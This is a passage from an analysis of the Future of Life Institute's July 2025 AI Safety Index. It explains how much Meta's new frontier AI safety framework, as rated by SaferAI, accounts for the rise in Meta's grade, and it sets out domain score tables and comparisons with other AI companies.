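Meta's lead in risk identification comes almost entirely from threat modelling, for which SaferAI gave it 69 per cent, compared with 41 for Anthropic. Meta got only 13 per cent for covering known risks, and zero for open-ended searches for unknown ones. In risk analysis, Meta got 90 per cent for the promise to stop development, by far the highest rating on that criterion. But the criterion makes up only about 3 per cent of the overall rating, so it added about 3 of Meta's 26 percentage points.

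Under risk treatment, SaferAI gave Meta zero for its measures to control access to a model and 2 per cent for its methods for proving that a model is safe. Under governance, it gave Meta 75 per cent for a defined procedure for deciding whether to go ahead, but zero for oversight by the board or any other body. Meta got zero for having an executive in charge of risk, while Anthropic got 75 per cent.

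When SaferAI published its ratings on 17 July, TIME reported 22 per cent for Meta, four points lower than in the Index. FLI had copied SaferAI's ratings on 24 June from a database that SaferAI was still updating. The other four companies' scores fell by only one or two points, and Meta still came third. Meta had scored 14 per cent in October 2024, before the framework existed, a figure that MLex's *AI companies' risk-management regimes are largely inadequate, reports find* (2025) also gives. SaferAI had made its method more detailed since then, so the framework may not account for all of the gain.

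### Why the panel gave it a D+

The reviewers gave Meta 1.50 for Safety Frameworks, the same score as Google DeepMind and xAI, although SaferAI had rated Meta's framework higher than the other two. FLI attributes such differences to the weights its reviewers chose. SaferAI weights its four categories equally, but one reviewer gave more weight to treatment and governance, arguing that without someone who has the power to act, "the quality of risk understanding is kind of moot".

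That choice changes Meta's rank. With SaferAI's equal weights, Meta places ahead of Google DeepMind and xAI, but on the average of treatment and governance alone it places last of the three, with 17 per cent to Google DeepMind's 19.5 and xAI's 20.5. Letter grades are also coarse, so a reviewer could easily give three weak frameworks the same mark. The tie therefore does not suggest that the panel ignored SaferAI's evidence.

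The panel praised Meta's provisions for threat modelling and ongoing monitoring. SaferAI's ratings support the praise for threat modelling much better than the praise for monitoring. SaferAI gave Meta 26 per cent for continuous monitoring, about the same as Google DeepMind and less than half of Anthropic's 56 per cent. The panel may have been thinking of Meta's plan to track each model against its reference class throughout development.

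They criticised all five frameworks for covering too few risks and lacking outside oversight. They also found that no company had concrete pause triggers that outsiders could verify, or a reliable way to enforce a pause. This is compatible with SaferAI's score of 90 per cent for Meta's halt policy, which concerns a different part of the promise. Meta is clear that it will stop if it cannot control a critical risk, but much less clear about how anyone would know that a model had reached that point. SaferAI gave it zero for quantitative risk thresholds.

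### How much of the rise the framework explains

FLI did not give a reason for Meta's better grade, so any explanation has to come from the scores. The index's results section describes the July scores without explaining the change. In the press release, Hardin attributes OpenAI's rise partly to its whistleblowing policy and greater openness but doesn't explain Meta's. FLI's two-page summary credits "some companies" with expanding their frameworks in promising ways but doesn't name them. In the next edition, FLI wrote that Meta's new safety framework "may support more robust future disclosures", but that is a hope about later reports and doesn't explain the July grade.

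| Domain | December 2024 | July 2025 | Change | Effect on Meta's overall score | Average change, other five companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk Assessment | 1.50 | 1.00 | -0.50 | -0.08 | -0.31 |
| Current Harms | 1.18 | 1.65 | +0.47 | +0.08 | +0.26 |
| Safety Frameworks | 0.35 | 1.50 | +1.15 | +0.19 | +0.62 |
| Existential Safety | 0.17 | 0.33 | +0.16 | +0.03 | -0.26 |
| Governance & Accountability | 0.80 | 0.85 | +0.05 | +0.01 | +0.46 |
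| Information Sharing | 0 | 1.00 | +1.00 | +0.17 | +0.99 |

(The last column covers the five other companies in both editions. The domain scores imply an overall rise of 0.39 for Meta, while the published totals give 0.41.)

The Safety Frameworks score contributes 1.50 ÷ 6 = 0.25 points to Meta's total of 1.06. If Meta had published no framework, it would probably have received a zero in this category, as Zhipu AI did after making the same promise in Seoul. Meta's total would then have been about 0.81, which is a D-, so it didn't need the framework to avoid an F.

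It would have been enough on its own, though. If only the Safety Frameworks score had changed since December, Meta's total would have been 0.86, also a D-. To reach a D, Meta needed both the framework and its gains elsewhere. Given its other July scores, it needed at least 1.17 in Safety Frameworks, so even a D in that domain would have left it with a D- overall.

Compared with December, the framework directly added 0.19 points to Meta's total, or 49 per cent of the rise. Some of this may reflect easier marking. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks in December, and their scores in this domain rose by an average of 0.76. All three had revised their documents, but the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had also relaxed its grading scale. In the first edition, a C required an external mechanism that encouraged compliance, according to FLI's grading sheet. In the second, it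 required only moderate confidence that the framework would prevent a catastrophe. If Meta's framework had existed in December and earned the same 0.80 as Google DeepMind's, Meta's total would have been about 0.74, barely enough for a D-.

Information Sharing accounts for another 43 per cent of the rise, but Meta's gain there probably came more from FLI's changes to the domain than from changes at Meta. FLI had removed lobbying and the survey deduction from the domain, while Meta's leaders still played down extreme risks. The other companies' scores rose by 0.99 on average, almost exactly as much as Meta's. OpenAI and Google DeepMind, whose lobbying the reviewers had also criticised in December, gained 2.12 and 1.87 points. Some of the companies had become more open, so the average rise doesn't reflect the new method alone.

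Meta gained 0.47 in Current Harms, almost enough to offset its loss in Risk Assessment. The framework covers nothing that FLI measures under Current Harms, and FLI assessed a newer model with partly different tests.

The framework may also have helped Meta indirectly in Existential Safety, where FLI listed it as part of the company's strategy. Meta's score there rose by 0.16, while four of the other five companies' scores fell and Zhipu AI's stayed at zero. Even if the framework produced that whole gain, it would account for only 0.03 more points of the rise in Meta's overall score, bringing its share to 56 per cent.

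Meta's score for Risk Assessment fell, although a working framework should have led to better testing. Meta released Llama 4 two months after publishing the framework, and under the framework's rules the release implies that Meta had judged the model's risk to be moderate. FLI's grading sheet notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind reported how their new models were classified under their safety frameworks, but it records no such classification for Llama 4.
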